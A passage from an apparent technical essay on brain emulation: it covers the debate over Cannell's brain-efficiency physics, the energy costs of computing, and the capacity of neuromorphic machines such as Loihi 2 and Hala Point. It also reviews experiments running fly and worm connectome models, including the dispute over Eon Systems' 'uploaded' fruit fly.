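In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel invited people to check Cannell's essay because he couldn't judge its physics himself. The post received more than 100 comments, many of them about wires.

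Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit a given distance. For example, all the data stored on Earth travels around the sun every year using almost no energy. Chips lose energy in their wires because the transistors at the ends need about 500 millivolts to switch, though a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in the wire. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so a voltage roughly a thousand times too high wastes roughly a million times too much energy. Engineers could avoid this by putting a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or by using a different kind of switch. Byrnes thinks some of these methods are sound in principle but very hard to manufacture, and he doesn't count on them soon.

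The wires in real chips use about as much energy as Cannell calculated, which he took as support for his model. This is weak evidence for the model, because ordinary electronics predicts the same thing. Byrnes gets a similar figure from the standard formula for charging a wire, in which the average energy per bit is ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. With typical capacitance and 500 millivolts, this comes to about 11 femtojoules per millimetre.

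Another participant, spxtr, looked for a wire that broke Cannell's limit. In a calculation reproduced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a one-watt signal loses 906 milliwatts in 100 metres of coaxial cable. In theory, the cable could carry 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times below even Cannell's lower figure. Cannell replied that he had meant the fine, tightly packed wires inside chips, and that real coaxial equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules. He regretted calling his figure "fundamental" and now described it as a trade-off between a wire's size and the energy it uses. He still finds it significant that evolution and engineers produced axons insulated with myelin, a fatty sheath, and chip wires that use similar amounts of energy.

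*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by DaemonicSigil, disputes the figures for switching. A device can recover part of the energy that represents a bit, and must lose only kT ln 2 as heat, however reliable the bit is. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to be analogue. The minimum energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version.

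Cannell answered that he was discussing conventional, irreversible computers, which do turn all of a bit's energy into heat, and that the 0.32 figure ignores the wiring a real multiplier needs. He accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation". This concession matters a lot for what anyone could ever build, but little for the next few decades, since almost nobody is working on reversible computers. DaemonicSigil argues more broadly that a claim about which inventions are practical is less certain than the second law of thermodynamics.

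The physicist Jess Riedel also doubted that the brain is near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), he said, for example, that the nerves that make a leg kick use far more energy than the limit requires for such a simple message. He thought this was partly because a nerve has many moving parts and needs redundancy. His view is compatible with Cannell's narrower claim, which allows for the energy such parts need.

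Gietelink Oldenziel named Byrnes, spxtr, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil as winners. He had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but the debate left him "much more skeptical", and he thought Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid. He still found many of the essay's points about design trade-offs sensible. He called himself a layman, so his verdict matters less than the arguments. It remains plausible that the brain is hard to beat with slow, irreversible devices and ordinary wires, but the arguments don't show that competitive AI hardware must be like a brain.

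### Whether electricity costs enough to matter

Even if Cannell's physics is right, energy use may not determine which machines people build. Byrnes argued that a machine as capable as a person could use 1,000 times the brain's power and still cost less per hour in electricity than his local minimum wage. That would be 20 kilowatts, or $2 per hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. He expected the world to run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity to run them. Another commenter said electricity was less than a tenth of the cost of computing. If so, chip designers may gain more by making chips cheaper or faster than by saving energy.

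Cannell himself estimated that running an AI agent on GPUs at one kilowatt would cost about $2,000 a year for power and cooling, while renting the GPUs would cost $5,000 to $20,000. He agreed that using 100 or 1,000 times as much energy as the brain would not rule out human-level AI, but thought that 10,000 times would make it uncompetitive. That limit may be too strict, because at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts costs $20 per hour, which is less than many professionals earn.

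Energy matters more for robots that carry their own batteries and for very large numbers of minds. Cannell pointed out that 5 terawatts, which he estimated was more than the world's whole supply, would run only 250 million minds at 20 kilowatts each. Efficient hardware would therefore do more to increase the number of digital minds than to make the first one arrive sooner.

AI that doesn't copy the brain may not need to do as much computation as the brain does. Sandberg (2016) argues in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that such an AI's energy use could depend on the energy needed to handle high-level concepts, not to fire billions of neurons. Cannell grants that the brain is probably inefficient at some newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. An upload can't take such shortcuts, so the energy argument for special hardware is stronger for uploads than for AI in general. However, most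 chip buyers don't want to run uploads.

### How Ma and Guo get 79%

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, claim far more for the brain than Cannell does. They put its energy efficiency at 79% of what Landauer's limit allows, based on this calculation:

6.24×10^18 FLOP/s × 128 bits × kT ln 2 = 2.37 W

They compare the result with the roughly 3 watts that the brain uses for computing and communication, and 2.37 is 79% of 3.

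The FLOP/s figure comes from an estimate that the brain can store 7.48×10^18 bytes. Ma and Guo assume that the brain processes this entire store every 50 milliseconds, and that each operation involves three 64-bit numbers. To get such a large store, they assume that the exact timing of spikes carries information down to the Planck time, 5.4×10^-44 seconds, although a spike lasts about 10^40 times as long. They acknowledge that the true resolution is unknown and suggest that it might be between attoseconds and picoseconds (10^-18 to 10^-12 seconds), which is still far coarser than the Planck time.

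Ma and Guo also assume that groups of five neurons nest inside larger groups in a four-layer fractal, with each layer adding storage. Their more conservative estimate omits the nesting but still uses the Planck time, and gives 8.24×10^15 bytes, about 900 times less. With that figure, the same formula gives an efficiency of less than 0.1% instead of 79%, or about 0.01% if the comparison is with the brain's full 20 watts. They cite the high efficiency as support for their theory of the brain, but that result follows from the theory's most extreme assumptions, so it can't confirm them.

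### From limits to forecasts

The brain shows that a physical device can do everything a human mind does on 20 watts. No known law of physics prevents people from building another such device, or a better one. But the brain grows from living cells, and engineers can't learn from its existence alone how to build an equivalent out of silicon, or how long that would take.

A blog post also called *Energetics of the brain and AI* quotes an estimate that computers would take 120 years to match the brain's energy efficiency. The reasoning is that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times the brain's power, and that closing the gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency at three years each. But El Capitan, which draws about 30 megawatts, in theory has enough memory for two of the event-driven brain models described above.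 That is 15 megawatts per model, over 600,000 times less than 10 terawatts. The three-year doubling time is also doubtful. Katti and colleagues give a long-run average of 1.57 years, which would reduce the 120 years to 63, though they also say that progress is slowing. And AI doesn't need to be as efficient as a brain to be worth running.

Katti and colleagues believe that neuromorphic designs have an advantage in energy use, but they expect the first uses to be in sensors, drones and other robots. They think data centres are unlikely to install neuromorphic chips alongside GPUs in the near term, because the field lacks the hardware and software needed at that scale. They acknowledge that no existing approach matches the brain's low power consumption per neuron. Physical limits allow much better machines, but whether and when anyone builds them depends on engineering and on what customers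 will pay for.

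## What neuromorphic machines have achieved

The largest completed neuromorphic machines can hold one to two billion simple neurons and draw two to three kilowatts. Researchers have run only far smaller brain models on neuromorphic chips. The largest model based on a complete wiring diagram of a real brain seems to be of a fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons. The models are smaller mostly because connections use up a chip's memory long before neurons do.

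### From TrueNorth to Loihi

IBM unveiled its TrueNorth chip in 2014, under an American defence programme to develop a computer organised like a mammal's brain. According to Katti and colleagues, each chip had a million digital neurons and 256 million synapses, yet used only 65 milliwatts. IBM fitted in so many neurons by limiting each to 256 inputs. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) calls this limit unrealistic. The average in the human brain is about 2,000. IBM linked enough chips to reach 67 million neurons, but TrueNorth is now at the end of its life.

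The University of Manchester's SpiNNaker uses about a million small ARM processors, a type common in phones, connected by a network designed to carry spikes. It simulates neurons in software, so researchers can change the neuron model. Manchester researcher Oliver Rhodes explains in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026) that the group's systems put processors to sleep until a spike arrives. He also says that keeping memory close to the processor limits which algorithms can run.

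SpiNNaker has reached 235 million neurons, but its best-known brain simulation is much smaller. It uses a standard model of a patch of cortex with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, wired according to average connection probabilities rather than any individual's brain. SpiNNaker ran the model in real time in 2019 and used less energy than conventional supercomputers, as Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) recount in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*.

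BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, is closer to Mead's original idea because its neurons are analogue circuits. The first version had 3.9 million neurons. Its successor, BrainScaleS-2, performs about 9 billion operations per joule, compared with 400 billion for TrueNorth. Analogue circuits therefore don't guarantee efficiency, although the two figures are for different kinds of operation and BrainScaleS-2 uses an older manufacturing process.

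Intel's first Loihi chip had about 130,000 neurons and 128 million synapses. The company combined hundreds of these chips into Pohoiki Springs, a machine with over 100 million neurons. The Next Platform's *Sandia pushes the neuromorphic AI envelope with Hala Point supercomputer* (2024) reports that Intel let hundreds of researchers use its Loihi machines but did not sell them, and had no plans to sell their successor.

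### The billion-neuron machines

| Machine | Size | Status | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point (Intel) | 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses, up to 2,600 W | At Sandia National Laboratories since early 2024 | Research on algorithms, mainly for scientific computing |
| Darwin Monkey (Zhejiang University) | Over 2 billion neurons, over 100 billion synapses, about 2,000 W | Unveiled in August 2025 | Demonstrations of AI tasks |
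| SpiNNaker2 at Sandia | 175 million neurons | Installed in early 2025 | Heat-flow calculations |
| SpiNNaker2 in Dresden | 5 billion neurons planned | Under construction in 2024 | Unclear |
| DeepSouth (Western Sydney University) | 228 trillion synaptic operations per second planned | Due by April 2024, apparently with no public report of completion | None known |

Makers calculate a machine's neuron count by multiplying its number of cores by the number of neurons each core can hold. The count is therefore a capacity, and a maker can quote one without having run a network of that size. Hala Point has 140,544 cores that can each hold 8,192 neurons, for a total of 1.15 billion. Sandia's SpiNNaker2 has about 175,000 cores, and its makers allow 1,000 neurons per core, for a total of about 175 million.

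Intel compares Hala Point's neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain, and Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey's approaches a macaque's. Neither comparison accounts for synapses. With all their neurons in use, Hala Point supports about 111 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50. Intel says Hala Point "is not intended for neuroscience modeling".

Hala Point packs 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into a case the size of a microwave oven. In Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, lead researcher Craig Vineyard said his team was still developing algorithms that could use a machine of this size. The team was mostly interested in physics, chemistry and the environment. He expected neuromorphic machines to take over only some of a supercomputer's subsidiary tasks, not to replace conventional machines.

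Intel's best-known efficiency figure for Hala Point is 15 trillion operations per joule. Its engineers measured this on a network fed with random noise, after removing 90% of the connections and with only 10% of the neurons active. Even so, the figure is less than three times the 5.65 trillion that Katti and colleagues list for Nvidia's H100 GPU. In Intel's comparison, Hala Point has the advantage that it doesn't need to collect requests into batches to reach this efficiency, as GPUs commonly do.

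SpiNNaker2 is a newer version of the Manchester design, sold by the German company SpiNNcloud. eeNews Europe's *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* describes a machine under construction in Dresden with eight racks, 34,560 chips and room for 5 billion neurons. SpiNNcloud offers machines up to twice that size. Its co-chief executive Hector Gonzalez said that routing limits the size, because the machine must deliver every spike in time to update all neurons each millisecond. Sandia's much smaller version has 24 boards. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab*, the first work on it used random walks to calculate how heat flows through an object.

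Darwin Monkey consists of 15 servers with 64 chips each. Its makers report that it has done content generation, logical reasoning and mathematics (TechBriefly, *Zhejiang engineers build brain like computer with 960 chips*, 2025). They hope neuroscientists will use it for simulations (Live Science, *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*). The demonstrations suggest that the machine can run AI programs, but they aren't evidence that it can model a monkey's brain.

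DeepSouth was to use FPGAs, general-purpose chips whose circuits a user can rearrange. iTnews' *Western Sydney University to build supercomputer* repeats the university's claim that it could simulate networks "at the scale of the human brain". The planned 228 trillion synaptic operations per second match a brain with 1.7×10^14 synapses and an average firing rate of about 1.3 spikes per second. But this figure measures speed and doesn't show how many synapses the machine can store. Hala Point is already faster, at 380 trillion operations per second, yet it can hold less than a thousandth of a human brain's synapses.

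In January 2025, Kudithipudi and colleagues expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons to be available by 2026. None seems to have appeared. Katti and colleagues, surveying the field in 2026, still call Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 the most advanced neuromorphic processors, although Intel announced Loihi 2 in 2021. Recent experiments that put the wiring diagrams of real brains on these chips are more informative.

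### A fruit fly's brain on twelve chips

Wang and colleagues at Sandia started from an existing model of the adult fruit fly's brain made for ordinary computers. It has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The fly's connectome contains some 50 million synapses, but the model merges all synapses from one neuron to another into a single connection, leaving 15 million. The strengths of these connections never change, so the model can't learn. Every spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to arrive.

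A few neurons have too many connections to fit on any Loihi 2 core, since each core has only 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses. Most neurons have a modest number of connections, but one receives 10,356 and another sends out 9,783.

The team tried two ways of compressing the connections. In the first, a spike travels only once to each core that contains any of its targets, and a list on that core routes it to each one. This reduces the number of messages, but every connection still needs its own entry in memory. The team had to limit each neuron to 4,096 inputs, and the altered network took up 20 chips.

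The second method relies on many connections having the same strength. The team stored strengths as 9-bit whole numbers, which allows only 512 values. If 300 neurons connect to the same neuron with a strength of 1, a single entry can serve all of them. The most entries any neuron needed fell from 10,356 to 165, and the network fitted on 12 chips without removing any connections.

With this method, a neuron must send a separate message to each of its targets, which is practical because Loihi 2 handles small messages efficiently. Changing a shared entry also changes every connection that uses it, so the method is unsuitable for a brain that learns. The method also replaced one shortage with another, because the cores ran out of room for the instructions on where to send spikes, while on average 44% of their memory stayed empty. Each core ended up with about 97 neurons, just over 1% of its nominal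 capacity.

To check the result, the team stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which others fired. They also made all neurons fire at random at various rates, to find out how traffic affects speed. The comparison was with Brian 2, a widely used simulator for conventional computers:

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Brian 2: time per simulated second | Loihi 2: time per simulated second | Loihi 2's advantage |
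|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (sugar test) | 4.42 s | 0.054 s | 82 times |
| 0.5 | 10.1 s | 0.19 s | 54 times |
| 5 | 10.7 s | 0.95 s | 11 times |
| 40 | 14.0 s | 5.8 s | 2.4 times |

These figures are for time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. With steps of 1 millisecond, Loihi 2 was 356 times as fast as Brian 2 in the sugar test, but only 2.9 times as fast at the highest firing rate. Brian 2's run time barely depends on how many neurons fire, whereas Loihi 2's rises almost in proportion to the number of spikes. This is direct evidence that event-driven hardware gets its advantage from sparse activity. At firing rates common in recordings from the human brain, the advantage would be between tenfold and fiftyfold.

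However, the comparison did not include a simulator optimised for GPUs, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that a single GPU can simulate an insect's entire nervous system. The experimenters also switched off spike recording during the timed runs, because reading out spikes slows the chips considerably. The experiment therefore shows that Loihi 2 far outperforms a standard simulator, but not that it outperforms the best conventional hardware.

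Wang and colleagues compared speed but not energy, though other figures allow a rough estimate. If each chip drew its share of Hala Point's maximum power, the 12 chips would use 27 watts, more than a human brain uses. If each drew the half a watt that Rosen and colleagues measured on a nearly idle Loihi 2, the total would be 6 watts. In the sugar test at 0.1-millisecond steps, the chips ran up to 19 times faster than real time, so they would use less energy per simulated second than these figures suggest.

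The firing rates mostly matched Brian 2's, but one group of neurons fired too often and another too rarely. The team suspected two simplifications. They had reduced the strengths of 1,091 very strong connections to fit into 9 bits, and they had changed how the artificial stimulus reached the sugar neurons. When they made the same two changes in a conventional simulation, it deviated in the same way. The chips therefore ran the simplified model correctly, though this test could not show whether that model behaves like a fly.

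### A worm's nervous system on one chip

To make neuromorphic chips easier for neuroscientists to use, Rosen and colleagues wrote a program that translates NeuroML, a standard format for describing brain models, into a form that the Loihi 2 chip can run. They tested it on a model of the worm *C. elegans* with all 302 neurons and 3,119 synapses, but no muscles or body. They set the strength of each connection to the number of contacts that anatomists had counted between the two neurons.

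They stimulated two touch-sensing neurons towards the worm's rear for 300 milliseconds of simulated time. For comparison, they ran the same model in NEURON, a standard simulator, on an Nvidia Jetson, a small, low-power GPU computer. They also ran a version with only the 18 neurons that had responded on the chip, and another with only the two stimulated neurons, which aren't connected to each other.

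| Model | Loihi 2 time | NEURON time | Loihi 2 energy | NEURON energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 0.0243 s | 12.5 s | 0.0122 J | 11.7 J |
| 18 neurons | 0.0242 s | 18.6 s | 0.0123 J | 18.1 J |
| 302 neurons | 0.0258 s | 31.2 s | 0.0131 J | 28.5 J |

For the full model, Loihi 2 was 1,211 times as fast as the Jetson and used about 2,200 times less energy. It drew only 1.8 times less power, so nearly all of the energy saving came from finishing sooner. The energy comparison was stricter on Loihi 2, because Rosen and colleagues counted everything the chip used but subtracted the Jetson's idle power.

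The speed comparison is much less fair. NEURON took 12.5 seconds to simulate two unconnected neurons, or 0.8 milliseconds for each of the 15,000 time steps. The arithmetic for two neurons is trivial, so almost all of that time must be overhead. Much of the thousandfold advantage therefore comes from running a tiny network on software and a GPU that are poorly suited to it. Rosen and colleagues point out that the advantage grew with the size of the model, because Loihi 2's time hardly changed. But even the full model used only 9 of the chip's 128 cores and produced very few spikes. The fly experiment better shows what happens when a network is large and spikes often.

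Accuracy was mixed. On both machines, only the two stimulated neurons fired. Loihi 2's spike count was off by one per neuron, out of about 19. Rosen and colleagues also measured the mismatch in spike timing, which was 46% of the mismatch between Loihi 2 and random spikes at the same average rate. In the other 300 neurons, only the voltages changed. The correlation between the two machines' voltages was just 0.43, and 18 neurons responded on Loihi 2, compared with 13 in NEURON. Getting this close required a search for suitable settings, and each new model would need its own search. Because the other 300 neurons never spiked, the experiment hardly tested whether the chip reproduces the worm's network.

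Memory was again a concern. The 302-neuron model had 17 times as many neurons as the 18-neuron model but used 121 times as much memory. Rosen and colleagues conclude that storing and routing connections may limit larger models more than the number of neurons does. That is probably right, but the software may exaggerate the problem. The number of synapses grew only 25-fold, and the full model used about 210 bytes per synapse, compared with roughly 7 to 10 bytes per connection in the fly team's carefully tuned layout.

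### From Hala Point to a human brain

Intel's published figures for Hala Point's capacity and maximum power are a starting point for estimating what a model of a human brain would need. Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons, at 1.15 billion per machine, would take 75 machines drawing about 0.2 megawatts. Matching its 1.7×10^14 synapses, at 128 billion per machine, would take about 1,330 machines drawing 3.5 megawatts. The synapse estimate is the relevant one, because a brain model without most of its synapses is useless. At 3.5 megawatts, the model would use 170,000 times as much power as a brain, but less than a quarter of the 15 megawatts per brain model calculated earlier for the supercomputer El Capitan.

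Even 3.5 megawatts is far too low, because Hala Point can't store 128 billion independent synapses. Its cores have 192 kilobytes of memory each, or 27 gigabytes in total. That leaves less than two bits per synapse to record both its strength and which neurons it connects. The machine can reach 128 billion only if many connections share stored values. Image-recognition networks can do this because they apply the same small filter to every part of a picture, but one person's synapses don't repeat in this way.

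The fly experiment allows a more realistic estimate. It put 15 million connections on 12 chips, or 1.25 million per chip, compared with the 111 million that Intel's figures imply. Counting the 50 million synapses that were merged into those connections gives 4.2 million per chip. The right number depends on how many human synapses a model could merge without losing anything important. A third estimate uses the 8 bytes per synapse that Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for a simple spiking model, and divides the total memory required by Hala Point's memory.

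| Basis for the estimate | Hala Points needed | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's neuron capacity | 75 | 0.2 MW |
| Intel's synapse capacity | 1,330 | 3.5 MW |
| Fly experiment, counting original synapses | 35,000 | 92 MW |
| 8 bytes of memory per synapse | 50,000 | 131 MW |
| Fly experiment, counting merged connections | 118,000 | 307 MW |

The last three estimates roughly agree, and they are independent enough for that to be some evidence in their favor. They suggest that a human brain model on today's Loihi 2 chips would need around 100 megawatts at full power, give or take a factor of three. Actual power use could be lower, because the chips draw less when few neurons fire. At the half a watt per chip measured in the worm experiment, the range would be about 20 to 70 megawatts. Better software could also reduce the number of chips needed by filling the memory that the fly model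 left empty.

However, all of these estimates assume a very simple brain model, in which neurons are single points without dendrites. The fly's synapses have constant 9-bit strengths and, unlike those in the more complex human model described earlier, don't weaken or recover between spikes. Giving each synapse in a human brain the 16 bytes that the more complex model needs would take about 100,000 Hala Points and 260 megawatts. El Capitan could store the same model using 15 megawatts. This comparison covers only memory, and El Capitan might simulate the model slowly, but it means that present neuromorphic machines would probably not save any power in simulating a human brain.

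This is surprising for hardware whose main selling point is efficiency. The reason is that Loihi 2 keeps all its synapses in SRAM, a fast type of on-chip memory that takes up a lot of space per bit. GPUs and supercomputers use separate memory chips that are much denser, so Loihi 2 needs many more chips to hold the same model. Loihi 2 is also faster than a brain model requires. At its maximum rate, Hala Point could process each of its 128 billion nominal synapses about 3,000 times per second, whereas a synapse in the brain might receive one spike per second. A machine designed for emulation could trade much of this speed for more memory.

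Communication would also be a problem. Cores in Hala Point can exchange 3.5 petabytes per second in total, but the links between its chips carry only 5 terabytes per second, 700 times less. A human neuron's 2,000 or so synapses could be spread over hundreds of chips in different machines, and some of its spikes would have to cross a building. The power figures above don't include the cables and switches for this. The fly model avoided most of the problem because it had only about 107 connections per neuron and ran on 12 neighbouring chips. It saved memory by sending a separate message to every target, which would make the traffic in a human brain model much heavier.

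### What holds the hardware back

Denser memory is the most obvious need. Katti and colleagues hope to get it from new devices that keep their contents without power, store several bits in each cell, and sometimes do part of the arithmetic. IBM's research chip HERMES uses one such technology, phase-change memory, in which heat switches a material between two structures that conduct differently. But individual cells vary in behaviour, and the chip can't yet store connection strengths densely enough. Kudithipudi and colleagues add that manufacturers still find it hard to combine the new materials with standard chips.

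Software is a barrier even for existing machines. Kudithipudi and colleagues compare much neuromorphic programming to writing in a very low-level language. Each type of chip has its own neuron models and restrictions, so a program written for one often won't run on another. In conventional AI, a developer can write a network in PyTorch without knowing how a GPU works, but the fly team had to rearrange the entire connectome to suit the memory of individual cores. Katti and colleagues consider the main bottlenecks for Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 to be software, training and the shortage of suitable applications.

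The lack of a decisive application may matter most, because funding for further development depends on having one. Kudithipudi and colleagues contrast neuromorphic computing with quantum computing, which attracted billions of dollars partly because of a mathematical proof that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. Neuromorphic computing has no comparable proof. Its supporters can point to the human brain as a working example, but investors have found this less persuasive. Many of the tasks that seem to suit the hardware, such as learning continuously or coping with noisy data, are also hard to benchmark. Most users won't switch without a clear advantage, and few people outside specialist groups have access to a large machine to look for one.

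The same review lists manufacturing, testing and reliability among the difficulties of scaling up, but doesn't estimate how many chips would be needed. The fly-based estimates imply that modeling one human brain would take 41 to 136 million Loihi 2 chips. Each chip is small, but together they would contain as much silicon as 1.6 to 5.2 million H100 GPUs. A forecast cited in the review put the market for neuromorphic chips at $557 million in 2026. Chipmakers could produce far more of these chips if there were enough demand, but sales on that scale won't pay for the expansion.

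Kudithipudi and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic. They argue that some ideas in AI succeed because they suit the available hardware, not because they are better (the "hardware lottery"). If so, brain-like algorithms may have done poorly partly because researchers had to run them on GPUs, and larger neuromorphic machines would allow a fairer test. Common formats for exchanging models between chips are starting to appear, and the same technology can serve both tiny sensors and large data centres, so progress in one market could help the other. They also consider SpiNNaker2 and Loihi 2 flexible enough to simulate anything from detailed dendrites to the average activity of whole brain regions.

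The hardware lottery argument is reasonable, but it can't be used to predict whether brain-like algorithms will win. Brad Aimone, who worked on the fly model at Sandia, believes that the advantages of neuromorphic computers will be clearest at realistic brain-like scales. The fly results partly support him, because Loihi 2 did best when activity was sparse, as it often is in large brains. The results also show that a real brain's wiring takes up a lot of hardware. At the density the team achieved, all 1,152 chips of Hala Point would hold fewer than a hundred copies of the fly model.

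## Brain models run so far, from the worm to the human scale

A computer can run a brain model correctly even if the model is nothing like the brain. The Sandia team's fly experiment, for example, compared the Loihi 2 chips with another computer, not with a fly. To learn whether a wiring diagram contains enough information to reproduce what an animal does, researchers have to compare running models with living animals. They have done this best with very small animals, because nobody has yet completed a connectome, or full wiring diagram, for any mammal.

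### Worms and zebrafish

Critics of emulation often ask why nobody has a convincing simulation of the worm *C. elegans*, 40 years after biologists mapped its connections. One reason is that the map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is, or even whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Modellers have to get this information from recordings of live worms, or guess.

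BAAIWorm, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is a detailed attempt to simulate the worm. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a biophysical model of the circuit linking the worm's senses to its movements, coupled to a simulated body and environment. When the body moves, its sensory input changes, and the circuit sends new commands to the muscles. Zanichelli and colleagues say that embodied worm models now reproduce specific behaviours, far fewer than a worm's full range.

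The recordings needed for a better model are hard to make. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the best ones capture about half the neurons of a worm held still, and less than a third of those in a worm free to crawl. They last only minutes. A crawling worm is harder to record because its head, 50 micrometres wide, swings nearly twice that distance every second, and its body bends into shapes that no current algorithm can follow.

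The lack of a worm emulation is therefore weaker evidence against emulation than it seems, since a small brain isn't necessarily easy to measure. But measurement is also an obstacle to human emulation. Microscopes can follow at most about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, and nobody can record every neuron in a human brain. Emulators would have to work out how most neurons behave from their structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

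Zebrafish larvae are easier to record, and microscopes can image nearly the whole brain. ZAPBench, a benchmark that Google Research and its partners released in 2025, uses a recording of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva. It tests how well a program can predict what the neurons will do next from a stretch of their past activity. The partners are also reconstructing the same fish's connectome, so researchers will be able to check whether knowing the wiring improves the predictions.

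A program could score well by extrapolating from statistical patterns in the recording without reproducing what causes them, so a good score would not by itself make it an emulation. The recording shows calcium levels, which rise and fall too slowly to reveal every spike. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

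### What the fly's wiring predicts

The best evidence that a connectome can predict behaviour comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published the model of the whole adult brain that Sandia later put on Loihi 2. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little the model adds to the connectome. Every neuron has the same threshold, time constant and other settings. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, multiplied by one constant for the entire brain, which the team set by trial and error.

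Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the fly brain model spread activity through the network to neurons involved in feeding. Stimulating touch-sensitive neurons on the antennae activated a grooming circuit. Schons says the patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. However, most of the virtual brain was inactive during the feeding test, and the model did not fly, court or learn. The tests showed only that the wiring determines some simple responses.

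Another fly model, by Lappalainen and colleagues, combines wiring with training. They connected virtual versions of 64 types of neurons the way they are connected in the fly's visual system, then trained the network to detect motion in video clips. Michigan Public (2024) reported that it also predicted the responses of neurons in real flies that had watched the same videos in earlier studies. The team had not trained it on those responses, so this is good evidence that the wiring limits how a working network can behave. But the circuit is a template drawn from many similar parts of the connectome, so the model is generic rather than a copy of one fly's vision.

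### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The announcement carried in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* describes these behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then posted that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly".

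The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes joining Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activate matching sensory neurons.
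2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Some set the walking speed, some steer, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
4. Ready-made controllers turn these commands into movements, which change what the fly senses.

The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron would affect the body, and used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000. The company calls the visual system's activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. Eon also says the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover the full range of a fly's behaviour.

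The reported accuracy figures also warrant caution. According to Eon's announcement, the earlier, disembodied brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, and Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives 91% for the embodied fly. The technical account contains neither figure, and even if correct, neither would measure how much of a fly's normal behaviour the model reproduces.

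Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon simulated none of the about 15,000 nerve cord neurons that a real fly uses to turn commands into leg movements. A short script telling the simulated fly to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in levels, but Preserving Hope replies that by this definition Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload. Andregg explains in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body, and says the company plans to scan a brain and body together.

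Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made the same objection through an experiment in *The digital sphinx*. They attached a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They kept the worm's connections fixed, but trained a separate network to translate the activity of its motor neurons into leg movements. They used deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a higher score. Although the worm has no legs, the fly's body learned to walk.

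This shows that realistic movement is poor evidence of a realistic brain when a trained network connects the brain to the body. But the sphinx experiment may differ from Eon's method. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, whereas Eon describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. Reviewers of the experiment noted that Eon had released no paper or code, so Brunton's team had nothing precise to refute. The reviewers also wanted to see whether a random network or a shuffled connectome would do equally well. Without those tests, the experiment can't rule out that the worm's circuits helped, since crawling and walking both need a rhythm.

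Shiu partly agreed with the critics, telling The Transmitter that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be better names. Eon's system is useful engineering because it lets a connectome-based model choose between several behaviours as its surroundings change. But the choices were so simple that the video can't show whether the fly's wiring was necessary for them.

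### The male fly's nervous system

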